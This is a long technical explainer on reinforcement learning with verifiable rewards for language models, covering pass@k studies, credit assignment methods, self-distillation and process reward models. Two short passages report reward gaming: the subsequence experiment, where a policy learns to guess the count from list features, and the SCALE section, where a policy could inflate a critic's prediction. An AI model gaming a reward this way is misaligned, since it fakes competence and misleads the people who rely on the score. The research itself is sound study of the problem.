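Yue and colleagues made this comparison with real models. For maths, they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each with a version that another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They also tested models trained for programming and for maths problems with pictures, using values of $k$ as high as 1,024.

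The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. DAPO-32B, a stronger trained model, was nearly 30% ahead of its base model on the 2024 AIME at $k = 1$ but fell behind as $k$ increased.

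In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. The trained models' pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so they were still far from reliably solving on the first attempt what the base model could solve within 256.

Less varied output explains part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues made the trained policy sample more randomly, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also found that the base model was as likely to produce the trained policy's solutions as its own more typical ones. They checked this on only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model, so the pass@k curves are much better evidence.

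A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions did better than its base model at every $k$. A network of the same size could therefore become more skilled than RLVR had made it, but the extra skill came from DeepSeek-R1.

An average can still hide discoveries. If training brings ten problems within reach and loses thirty, pass@k simply falls. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted individual problems by which model solved them, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts depending on the task:

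| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (maths only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Some of these changes are luck. If a problem has a success rate of one in 8,192 both before and after training, and is attempted 8,192 times at each point, it will appear gained about 23% of the time and lost another 23%. But luck produces gains and losses equally often, so it can't explain why losses outnumber gains 175 to 48.

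The type of training also matters. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one maths dataset, separately with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, and tested the results on six benchmarks with 256 attempts per problem. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 101 problems that the original model had failed and failed 50 that the original had solved. After reinforcement learning, it gained 48 problems and lost 112.

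### Whether longer training helps

ProRL, the recipe behind the first model in the table, was meant to show that RLVR can discover new solutions if it runs long enough. It adds several measures to GRPO to keep a long run from narrowing too early, including periodically resetting the reference model used in the KL penalty so that the policy can keep moving. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the argument that earlier experiments may have trained on a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin.

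Wu and colleagues did find discoveries in ProRL's models, mostly outside maths, including some in puzzles about dice or colouring the points of a graph. They offer two explanations. In some puzzles, the base model had the right idea but didn't use the required answer format, and training fixed that. In others, it could already produce the parts of a solution but rarely put them together correctly. After the same training, the models no longer solved some other puzzles, including some about family relationships.

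ProRL and *The Invisible Leash?* share four authors, and their results are compatible because a long run can make particular tasks solvable and still lose more problems than it gains overall. Longer training doesn't always help. After 30 updates in a separate run with a different recipe, the policy had gained 13 problems on an olympiad benchmark and lost 22. After 300 updates, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

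### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues argue that lucky guesses make base models look better than they are at large $k$. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct.

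Another comparison of DAPO-32B with its base model used an 8-billion-parameter language model to check the reasoning in each solution several times. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

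Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO tends to favour sound reasoning even though the checker sees only the answer. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. If a share $p_c$ of the rollouts reason soundly, their average advantage in a large group is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive, so training makes sound reasoning more common. But the policy must already produce some sound reasoning for this to happen, so the proof describes a useful kind of sharpening and doesn't establish discovery.

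The judge may have underrated the base model. Wu and colleagues found that the base model's replies on AIME 2024 averaged about 1,250 tokens, compared with 6,900 for the trained model. A judge that requires complete reasoning could reject a short solution that skips steps but is otherwise correct.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the base model's correct answers might be guesses, so they read its reasoning. Among problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, it had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 in GSM8K and 5 of 6 in the 2024 AIME, leaving out one unclear case. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that valid reasoning supported most correct answers in a random sample. Guesses probably inflate the base model's scores on AIME, but they can't explain why it also caught up in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely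 to pass every test by chance.

### When only the score improves

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, avoided the need for a judge by using two problems with exactly one best solution each. In activity scheduling, the model chooses the largest set of activities whose times don't overlap. In the other, it finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, this is 335, 452, 606, so the correct number is 3. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward for the right number alone, then checked whether it could also give the right items.

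On the subsequence problem, the policy soon stopped writing out its reasoning and just gave a number. Its majority answer over many attempts was right more often than the base model's, but it rarely listed the right items. A statistical model could predict the policy's answers fairly well from simple features of the input list, such as its length and how often the values rose ($R^2 = 0.74$), but could not predict the base model's answers from the same features. Training had therefore taught the policy to estimate the answer. When the reward was instead based on listing the exact items, the share of problems where the majority gave the right items rose from about 8% to 42%.

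In activity scheduling, by contrast, pass@256 for the exact schedule rose from 14% to 64% on problems of different lengths from those in training, even though the reward was still only for the number. By a 256-attempt standard, training found many new solutions. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to list the activities in a form the program could read, as with ProRL's puzzles.

### New solutions from familiar steps

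Training can produce solutions that are new for practical purposes just by sharpening steps the model already knows. Suppose a problem takes 30 independent steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It gets all of them right with probability $0.6^{30}$, or about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the success rate becomes $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%.

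Training on the 30-step problem alone would almost never produce a reward. The model would solve a five-step problem with the same kinds of steps $0.6^5$, or about 8%, of the time, which is enough to learn from. This is also consistent with the puzzle experiments in which Prakash and Buvanesh got past zero reward by adding smaller examples.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with models whose training data they controlled completely. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems of various lengths. An attempt counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

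On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whatever the training problems were, because the base model could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues call the 11–14 range the model's "edge of competence", and they found much less benefit from training on problems that were far easier or harder.

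This could explain much of the conflict with Yue and colleagues, whose benchmarks covered the kind of maths and programming that is common in pre-training data. If a base model can already solve most problems in a benchmark within a few hundred attempts, further training can raise its score at large $k$ only slightly but could lower it a lot.

The models still needed some exposure to a new setting before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues put the same arithmetic in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When pre-training included no simple examples from the new setting, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning didn't transfer the skill. With 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. These models were tiny and trained on narrow data, so the percentages won't apply directly to a frontier model.

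### Whether a policy can learn to combine skills

In the experiment above, the base model had already seen steps joined in shorter problems. It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which it apparently could. The models in that work knew functions that transform a string, such as one that rotates its letters, and learned to apply combinations of them that the base model couldn't handle.

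Results on Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, are also encouraging. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that a trained policy could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two maths skills separately usually failed on problems that required both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

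Experiments from 2026 mostly support the need for some examples of combining. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with disguised numbers. One set of problems asked for the result of several operations, and another gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on solutions that worked forwards, backwards, or both, using problems with 2 to 5 steps. GRPO then trained it on problems with 6 to 9 steps:

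| Methods in the fine-tuning examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

A policy that could already use both methods learned which one suited each kind of problem, but a policy that could use only one never learned the other. It either got better at the method it had or was already good at it. Reinforcement learning also extended the model's ability from chains of two problems to chains of three to five, but only if the fine-tuning examples had included chains of two. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts separately.

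Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. The conflict may come from how often the initial policy succeeds by chance. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. After supervised training on combinations, the model started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 50% with half as many tokens. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that RLVR can fail on even very simple combinations if the base model is poor, because a correct early step then leads to a correct final answer too rarely for training to reinforce it.

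### Late breakthroughs and outside help

Training can appear to have failed when the model only needed more updates to find a new solution. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of programming problems that the base model had never solved. The researchers first rewarded the share of tests each program passed, then switched to a pass/fail reward. For about 450 updates, the model passed all the tests less than 1% of the time. Then it suddenly found the key strategy and went on to solve nearly all the problems.

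*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found something similar in a game where a model must change its approach after its own failures. Training strengthened the model's existing habit below a threshold, but above it the model discovered how to switch approaches and did so across different rules. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on luck, so a single run could support either side of the debate. The fitted threshold didn't carry over to new model sizes, which limits its use for prediction.

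Developers can also bring in new solutions from outside. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models on maths problems. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points relative to the base models. Another method chose training problems by difficulty and added about 20 worked solutions from a teacher in each of three rounds. It raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points. This shows that a model can get past its starting limits with very few examples, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher.

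### What the mathematical results of 2026 add

Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof refutes the claim that trained systems can only repeat known solutions, because nobody had a proof before. But a solution that is new to mathematicians can still be one that the base model could have sampled. Yue and colleagues compare a trained policy with its base model, not with what people already know.

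The proof also doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Pre-training on mathematical writing, computation used on the problem itself, software tools and a mathematician's guidance could all have helped. A direct test would give the same tools, guidance and computation to a version of Claude from before reinforcement learning. If that version failed, the result would show how much the training helped in practice. It wouldn't show that the base model could never find the proof, because nobody could run enough attempts at a problem of that size to tell a success rate of one in a million from zero.

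## Credit assignment across the steps of an attempt

Credit assignment means working out which steps of a successful rollout to reinforce. Unlike exploration, it starts only once some rollouts succeed.

GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same advantage, so it reinforces the wrong turns in successful attempts and discourages the good steps in failed ones, as in the prime-number example. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as cooling some food and putting it away. Early in training, about 65% of the steps in successful attempts brought the policy no closer to the goal, and about 22% of the steps in failed attempts brought it closer.

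### A four-step example

Suppose a policy has to repair a bug and succeeds in 25% of its attempts. In one successful attempt it takes four steps. If we know the chance of success before and after each step, the change in that chance is the step's credit:

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Credit for the step | Credit from the outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the project's introduction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.75 |
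| Finds the faulty line | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Edits an unrelated file | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 | +0.75 |
| Corrects the line, and the tests pass | 0.70 | 1.00 | +0.30 | +0.75 |

The last column is the reward of 1 minus the average reward of 0.25, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The step credits also add up to 0.75, because the chance of success is a potential function, a running measure of how promising a position is.

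Suppose another attempt finds the faulty line in the same way but then deletes a file the program needs. The chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.10, and the attempt fails. If credit is based only on the outcome, every step gets −0.25, including the one that found the faulty line.

Over many attempts, these errors cancel. After finding the line, the policy succeeds 75% of the time, so this step receives +0.75 in three quarters of attempts and −0.25 in the rest. The average is +0.50, the correct credit. The unrelated edit averages +0.45, which looks far too high, but the average action at that point receives +0.50, so training still makes the edit less likely.

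This can take many attempts. A handful may be enough to show that one action succeeds 50 percentage points more often than another. But if the difference is 5 points and both success rates are near 50%, luck alone typically produces a gap of 5 points even with 200 attempts at each action. Longer attempts make the problem worse because each step tends to matter less and is followed by more steps that add random variation. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) found that most steps in a model's solutions to MATH problems hardly changed the chance of success.

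### Trying again from the middle

The most direct way to estimate these chances is to return to a point in the middle of an attempt and let the policy finish it several times. This is easy with text because it only requires feeding the partial solution back to the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues sample nine continuations from each point and use the share that pass as the chance of success. They use the continuations only to estimate credit and train the policy on the original attempt.

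With a sample of only nine, an estimate is typically off by about 0.14 if the true chance is 0.75, and the difference between two such estimates is off by about 0.2. That is usually accurate enough to notice the +0.50 step in the table, but not to tell the −0.05 step from a useless one. The errors are random, though, so they don't push training in any particular direction.

VinePPO uses these estimates in place of the predictions from PPO's second network, the critic. To test the critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each point and treated the share that succeeded as the true chance of success. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Yet it looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in rewards. A critic can score well on that measure by recognizing which problems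 are easy or hard, even if it can't tell which steps help.

VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and several other methods on GSM8K and MATH, with models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and up to twice as long with the larger one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger one.

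Estimating credit would take much more compute for a long attempt. Nine continuations from each of fifty steps make 450, and if these average half the length of a full attempt, estimating credit for one attempt takes as much compute as generating 225 more full attempts. An agent that uses tools also needs its environment restored at every step, which takes more work than feeding the earlier text back into the model.

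### Predicting success with a critic

A critic makes only one prediction at each point, so a reliable one would save a lot of compute. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) begins by examining ordinary PPO critics on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million products. The critics ranked actions near the end of an attempt better than chance, but their rankings of actions far from the end were close to random.

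Their method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic, which predicts the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed. The critic learns this from the final results of past attempts. An action then earns credit for the change in the prediction, as in the four-step table, plus a share of later changes:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,(p_{t+l+1} - p_{t+l}),$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability before step $t$ and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula gives the step credits in the table. With $\lambda = 1$, it gives the final result minus the current prediction, or +0.75, +0.75, +0.25 and +0.30. Higher values rely less on the predictions in between, but they also give steps more credit for what happened later.

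On BFCL-v4, a test of calling software functions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SCALE averaged 51.75%. The average was 46.25% when training used no credit from the success predictions, and 39.75% when it used credit only for the immediate change. So the immediate-change credits shown in the table did worse than no such credit when an imperfect critic had to estimate them.

SCALE also reduces this credit when the critic's predictions are poor. Suppose 25% of the attempts in a batch succeed. Always predicting 0.25 gives a mean squared error of 0.1875. If the critic's error is 0.12, that is 36% lower. SCALE multiplies this 36% by the share of variance the critic explains, which is also 36% if its predictions are right on average, to get a weight of 0.13. Removing the weighting lowered the BFCL-v4 score by 3.75 points.

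Both measures assess predictions across a whole batch, so they share the weakness of the measure that made PPO's critic look well trained. A critic could receive a high weight because it recognizes easy tasks and still rank actions badly.

### Looking back from a success

Hindsight methods estimate how much more likely an action becomes once we know that the attempt succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)},$$

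where $s$ is the situation and $a$ the action. The ratios for the four steps in the table are 1, 3, 0.93 and 1.43. Finding the faulty line tripled the chance of success, so the policy would be three times as likely to do it in a successful attempt as in general.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates such ratios with a method called HCAPO. HCAPO puts the successful final state into the policy's prompt and measures the probability the policy then assigns to each action it took. The policy doesn't have to generate any new text, so this takes only 8.3% of training time. HCAPO adds the resulting credit to GRPO's ordinary advantage.

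HCAPO only approximates the exact ratio. It divides each action's probability by the average for all actions in the same attempt, rather than by that action's probability without the hint. An obvious action, such as opening the only door in a room, could therefore get a high score just because it was always likely. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's reasoning ability, so its estimates may be less precise with small models.

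The method did make attempts more direct. WebShop attempts took about 5.8 steps on average after training, compared with 7.8 after GRPO.

### Comparing attempts that meet

Different attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation, especially in games and shops. Cheng and colleagues use this in GraphGPO:

1. They join all eight attempts at a task into one graph, merging identical situations into a single point.
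2. For each point, they find the shortest recorded route to success, even if it combines parts of different attempts.
3. They compare the actions taken from the same point and give more credit to those that led closer to the goal.

In the bug example, the successful attempt and the one that deleted a file both reach the point where the policy has found the faulty line. Because the policy can succeed from there, finding the line gets the same step credit in both attempts, and the deletion is blamed for the failure.

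A point that occurs only once gets no step credit, so the action taken there keeps only the advantage of the whole attempt. That makes the method a poor fit for free-form reasoning, where two attempts rarely contain exactly the same text. Because the method uses the shortest route, a point from which one attempt succeeded at once looks very close to the goal, even if that attempt was lucky and several others failed from there.

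Building the graph and calculating the credits took 0.13 seconds per update, while the rest of the update took almost five minutes. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a small model that reads images succeeded 87.0% of the time with this method, compared with 67.1% with GRPO.

### Tracing the parts of the final check

Two situations can look the same in a log but differ in facts that affect the check's result. In *VICT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore derive credit from the check itself. In ThinkingBox's hotel example, the check tested whether the booking included the quiet-room request and whether the support ticket was resolved. Ordinary training combines such conditions into one pass or fail and discards the individual results.

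VICT needs engineers to write an adapter that exposes each condition separately. A program first confirms that the conditions together reproduce the checker's original score. It then searches the log for the action that satisfied, broke or revealed each condition. To find out which conditions mattered, it changes their marks and recalculates the score without new rollouts. VICT then applies an adjustment of limited size to the actions linked to those conditions, or none if the evidence is unclear.

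Suppose an agent adds the request to the booking but closes the ticket with the wrong resolution. The attempt fails, and VICT assigns the extra blame to the action that closed the ticket. The booking change still gets the failed attempt's negative advantage, because VICT adds to that advantage without replacing it.

Tests on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model suggest that the links between actions and conditions matter:

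| How the policy received credit | WebShop success |
|---|---|
| Final result only (GRPO) | 66.1% |
| Conditions linked to random actions | 67.3% |
| Credit only for final actions, such as the purchase | 75.4% |
| A direct reward for each condition | 78.2% |
| VICT | 83.6% |

The adapters took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work. The method doesn't work directly with a judge model that gives one overall score, because such a score has no separate conditions to trace. Li and colleagues claim only that the log connects a credited action to a condition that affected the result, not that the action caused the success.

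### Results on the same two benchmarks

The four methods for agents all have results on ALFWorld and WebShop with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows success rates:

| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: method | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: method | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight (Tan and colleagues) | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% | 8.3% of total time |
| Shared situations (Cheng and colleagues) | 83.3% | 95.3% | 75.0% | 80.3% | 0.04% |
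| Tracing the check (Li and colleagues) | 77.6% | 93.7% | 66.1% | 83.6% | 11.9–16.7%, plus the adapters |
| Success-aware critic (Liu and colleagues) | 77.6% | 97.4% | 66.1% | 83.8% | time per update close to GRPO's, measured on other tasks |

Each method improved on GRPO by at least 5 points on both benchmarks, which is good evidence that step-level credit helps. The evidence about which method is best is much weaker, because GRPO scored 66.1% on WebShop in three of the papers and 75.0% in the fourth. That difference is nearly as large as the one between the best and worst methods. Tan and colleagues also took their baseline results from earlier papers, and their lead over GiGPO, an older method that also compares actions from shared situations, was about 1 point, well within the variation between runs.

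Attempts in these experiments were also short. VICT's runs allowed at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. ALFWorld scores are close to the maximum. These results don't show how well the methods would work on attempts with hundreds of steps, where credit assignment is hardest.

The methods also differ in how much they depend on something other than the original check. VinePPO applies the checker to every continuation, so its estimates can be wrong only because of flaws in the checker or chance in sampling. GraphGPO and VICT also use recorded results, but they can credit the wrong action if two situations only appear identical or an adapter contains a mistake. SCALE and HCAPO rely on a model's estimates. A policy could learn to raise SCALE's predicted chance of success without improving the real one, although the critic keeps learning from checked results and could correct the mistake,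 unlike a fixed reward model.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation supplies a target for every token. The model first acts as a student, writing an attempt when given only the problem. The same model then acts as a teacher, with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution or feedback. At each point in the student's attempt, the teacher assigns its own probabilities to the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

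*VASPO* (2026) credits the method to Zhao and colleagues, who introduced it the same year, and writes the quantity that training minimizes as

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\Big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\ \Big\|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

averaged over problems and attempts. Here $x$ is the problem, $z$ is the extra information, $y$ is the student's attempt of $T$ tokens, and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The update changes only the student's side. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself.

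Self-distillation and GRPO would treat the rollout that got 77 by luck differently. That rollout listed 9 in place of 2 and 7. Suppose that after the rollout has listed 3 and 5, the student gives 7 a probability of 70% and 9 a probability of 30%. The teacher, with the correct list in its prompt, might give them 98% and 2%. Self-distillation would make 9 less likely at this point, while GRPO would make it more likely because the final answer passed.

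Instead of a verified solution, the extra information can be feedback, the model's own earlier attempts, instructions to be concise, or answers chosen by majority vote (*What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, 2026). Dwarkesh Patel sees self-distillation as a way for models to learn on the job. After a long work session, a model with the whole session in its context could teach a copy that lacks it, without a checkable reward. But if the model drew the wrong lesson from the session, it would teach that lesson too.

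### Where self-distillation goes wrong

A teacher with the solution can recommend steps that make sense only to someone who has seen it. For example, it may favour stating the answer straight away, but a student who copies this without the solution is guessing. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that information specific to one problem may not transfer reliably to the student. It also cites work in which self-distillation made reasoning models worse by suppressing their habit of checking and correcting themselves. This is probably because a model with the solution in its prompt has little need to write "wait, let me check that", so it gives those words a low probability.

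The teacher's targets also become less useful after the student's first serious error, because the teacher then has to continue a line of reasoning that it would never have started. Patel mentions a possible fix in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the error onwards. *PAST* (2026) points out that the standard teacher also sees the attempt only up to the current token, so it can't use what happened later to judge an earlier step.

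Researchers also disagree about whether the method works because the teacher passes on knowledge from the solution. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) argues in its title that such teachers work as "thinking switches", changing how the student reasons without adding knowledge. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) takes up the same question. One test is to give the teacher the solution to a different problem. If the student improves just as much, the content of the right solution can't be the main cause.

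*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) relies more on the original check. The checker's result determines whether an attempt's tokens become more or less likely, and the gap between teacher and student determines only by how much. A bad teacher can therefore make a token's update too large or too small, but can't reverse its direction. However, the lucky 9 would still become more likely, because the attempt passed.

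### When the final result is enough

With enough attempts, the outcome alone gave the right credit in the four-step example. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a more general result. Their method looks for a set of step rewards that add up to the observed total in each recorded attempt, then trains a policy on those step rewards. When the step rewards predict how well a policy will do, the error is at most about

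$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of recorded attempts and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. To keep the bound the same with twice as many steps, a developer needs eight times as many attempts. That is expensive, but far better than a cost that doubles with every extra step.

The result depends on $C$, which compares how often the new policy takes each action in each situation with how often the recorded attempts did. $C$ can stay small if many paths lead to the same situation, as in ALFWorld. The theorem is less reassuring for free-form reasoning, where the situation is all the text written so far. Only one path leads to each situation, so $C$ grows with the length of the attempt. For example, a policy that becomes twice as likely to take each of 20 particular steps becomes about a million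 times as likely to produce the whole sequence.

Jia and colleagues also prove that it is safe to reward each step by the change in expected reward, as the four-step table does, but that rewarding each step by the level of expected reward can lead to a worse policy. In the example, rewarding the level would give the unrelated edit 0.70.

Step labels can still greatly reduce the amount of data needed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that learning to check a chain of $n$ steps takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples with outcome labels alone as with step labels. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The theorem by Jia and colleagues allows the number of examples to grow by such factors.

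*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* describes what the task itself must be like. In its simplified model, a policy chooses one of several known skills at each step and trains only on successful attempts. What matters is the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the policy chooses this skill})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{it chooses another})}.$$

Training makes the skill more likely if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if $\rho$ is below 1. If the right skill has a clear advantage at every step, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

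Some tasks offer almost no such advantage. Suppose a model reads 20 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and must multiply a secret selection of them, deciding for each number whether to include it. Any wrong selection still gives the right product half the time, so 19 correct choices out of 20 are no better than none. If the policy starts by choosing at random, a correct choice raises the chance of success by only one part in 524,288. Sampling fresh continuations from the middle of an attempt wouldn't help, because right and wrong choices lead to success almost equally often until the last few.

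Training can go wrong even on a task with two choices. Suppose the policy chooses A or B twice. Two As always pass, two Bs pass half the time, and a mixture always fails. If the policy chooses A with probability $p$, then starting with A succeeds with probability $p$ and starting with B succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. These are equal at $p = 1/3$. Below that, training makes B more common until the policy chooses it almost every time and succeeds only about half the time.

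Better credit assignment wouldn't prevent this. As long as the policy seldom chooses A, starting with B gives it a better chance of success, so even perfect estimates would favour B. They would favour A only if the policy already chose A more often, for example after supervised training on attempts that use A twice.

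## Process reward models

Running continuations from every step shows which steps helped, but developers pay for those continuations at each update. With a process reward model (PRM), they try to get similar information just from the text of the rollout. They train the PRM in advance on labelled steps, then use it to score each step the policy writes. For a problem $x$ and steps $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the score of step $i$ is

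$$r_i = R(x, z_1, \dots, z_i).$$

In mathematics, a step is usually one line of the solution, and its score depends only on the text up to that line. An outcome reward model (ORM) instead gives one score to the whole rollout. Once trained, neither kind of model needs an answer key, so developers can use either on problems that no checker covers.

### Three meanings of a step score

A PRM can predict whether a step is correct, how likely the rollout is to succeed from there, or how much the step changed that likelihood. The sum of the primes below 20 shows how these differ. Suppose the policy starts with a 25% chance of reaching 77 (the other chances in the table are invented too):

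| What the policy writes | Is the step correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step: lists all eight primes | yes | 0.90 | +0.65 |
| First step: lists 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19 | no | 0.90 | +0.65 |
| First step: says that a prime has exactly two divisors | yes | 0.25 | 0 |
| After listing the eight primes: adds that they are all below 20 | yes | 0.90 | 0 |

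The remark in the last row is correct but useless. It gets full marks for correctness, and it gets 0.90 for the chance of success because the rollout was already going well. It scores zero only on the third measure.

The list containing 9 comes from rollout 4, in which two errors cancelled out. This step is wrong, but its seven numbers add up to 77, so it scores as high as the correct list on the other two measures.

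The chance of success also depends on which policy continues the solution. A policy that rechecks its work will recover from many errors, so a wrong step lowers that chance only slightly, even though the step is just as wrong under any other policy.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, already separated the first two meanings. Their PRM predicted whether the steps so far were correct. They also treated their ORM's prediction after each step as an estimate of the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, divides later PRMs in the same way. It also describes work by Setlur and colleagues that scores progress, the third meaning.

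This distinction is easy to miss. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work did not formally define a correct step, and proposes that a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it. If a correct solution is any that ends in the right answer, the list containing 9 counts as a correct step. The definition avoids this only by assuming that a wrong step always leads to a wrong answer.

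### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The researchers labelled every step before the mistake "correct", and the mistake and every step after it "incorrect". They then dropped about 20% of the data, because some annotators disagreed too often with the others and some problems were ambiguous. This left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

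Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Annotators knew the right answer but were not shown a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one method. They marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and made progress towards the solution. They marked it neutral if it met every condition except the last, and negative otherwise.

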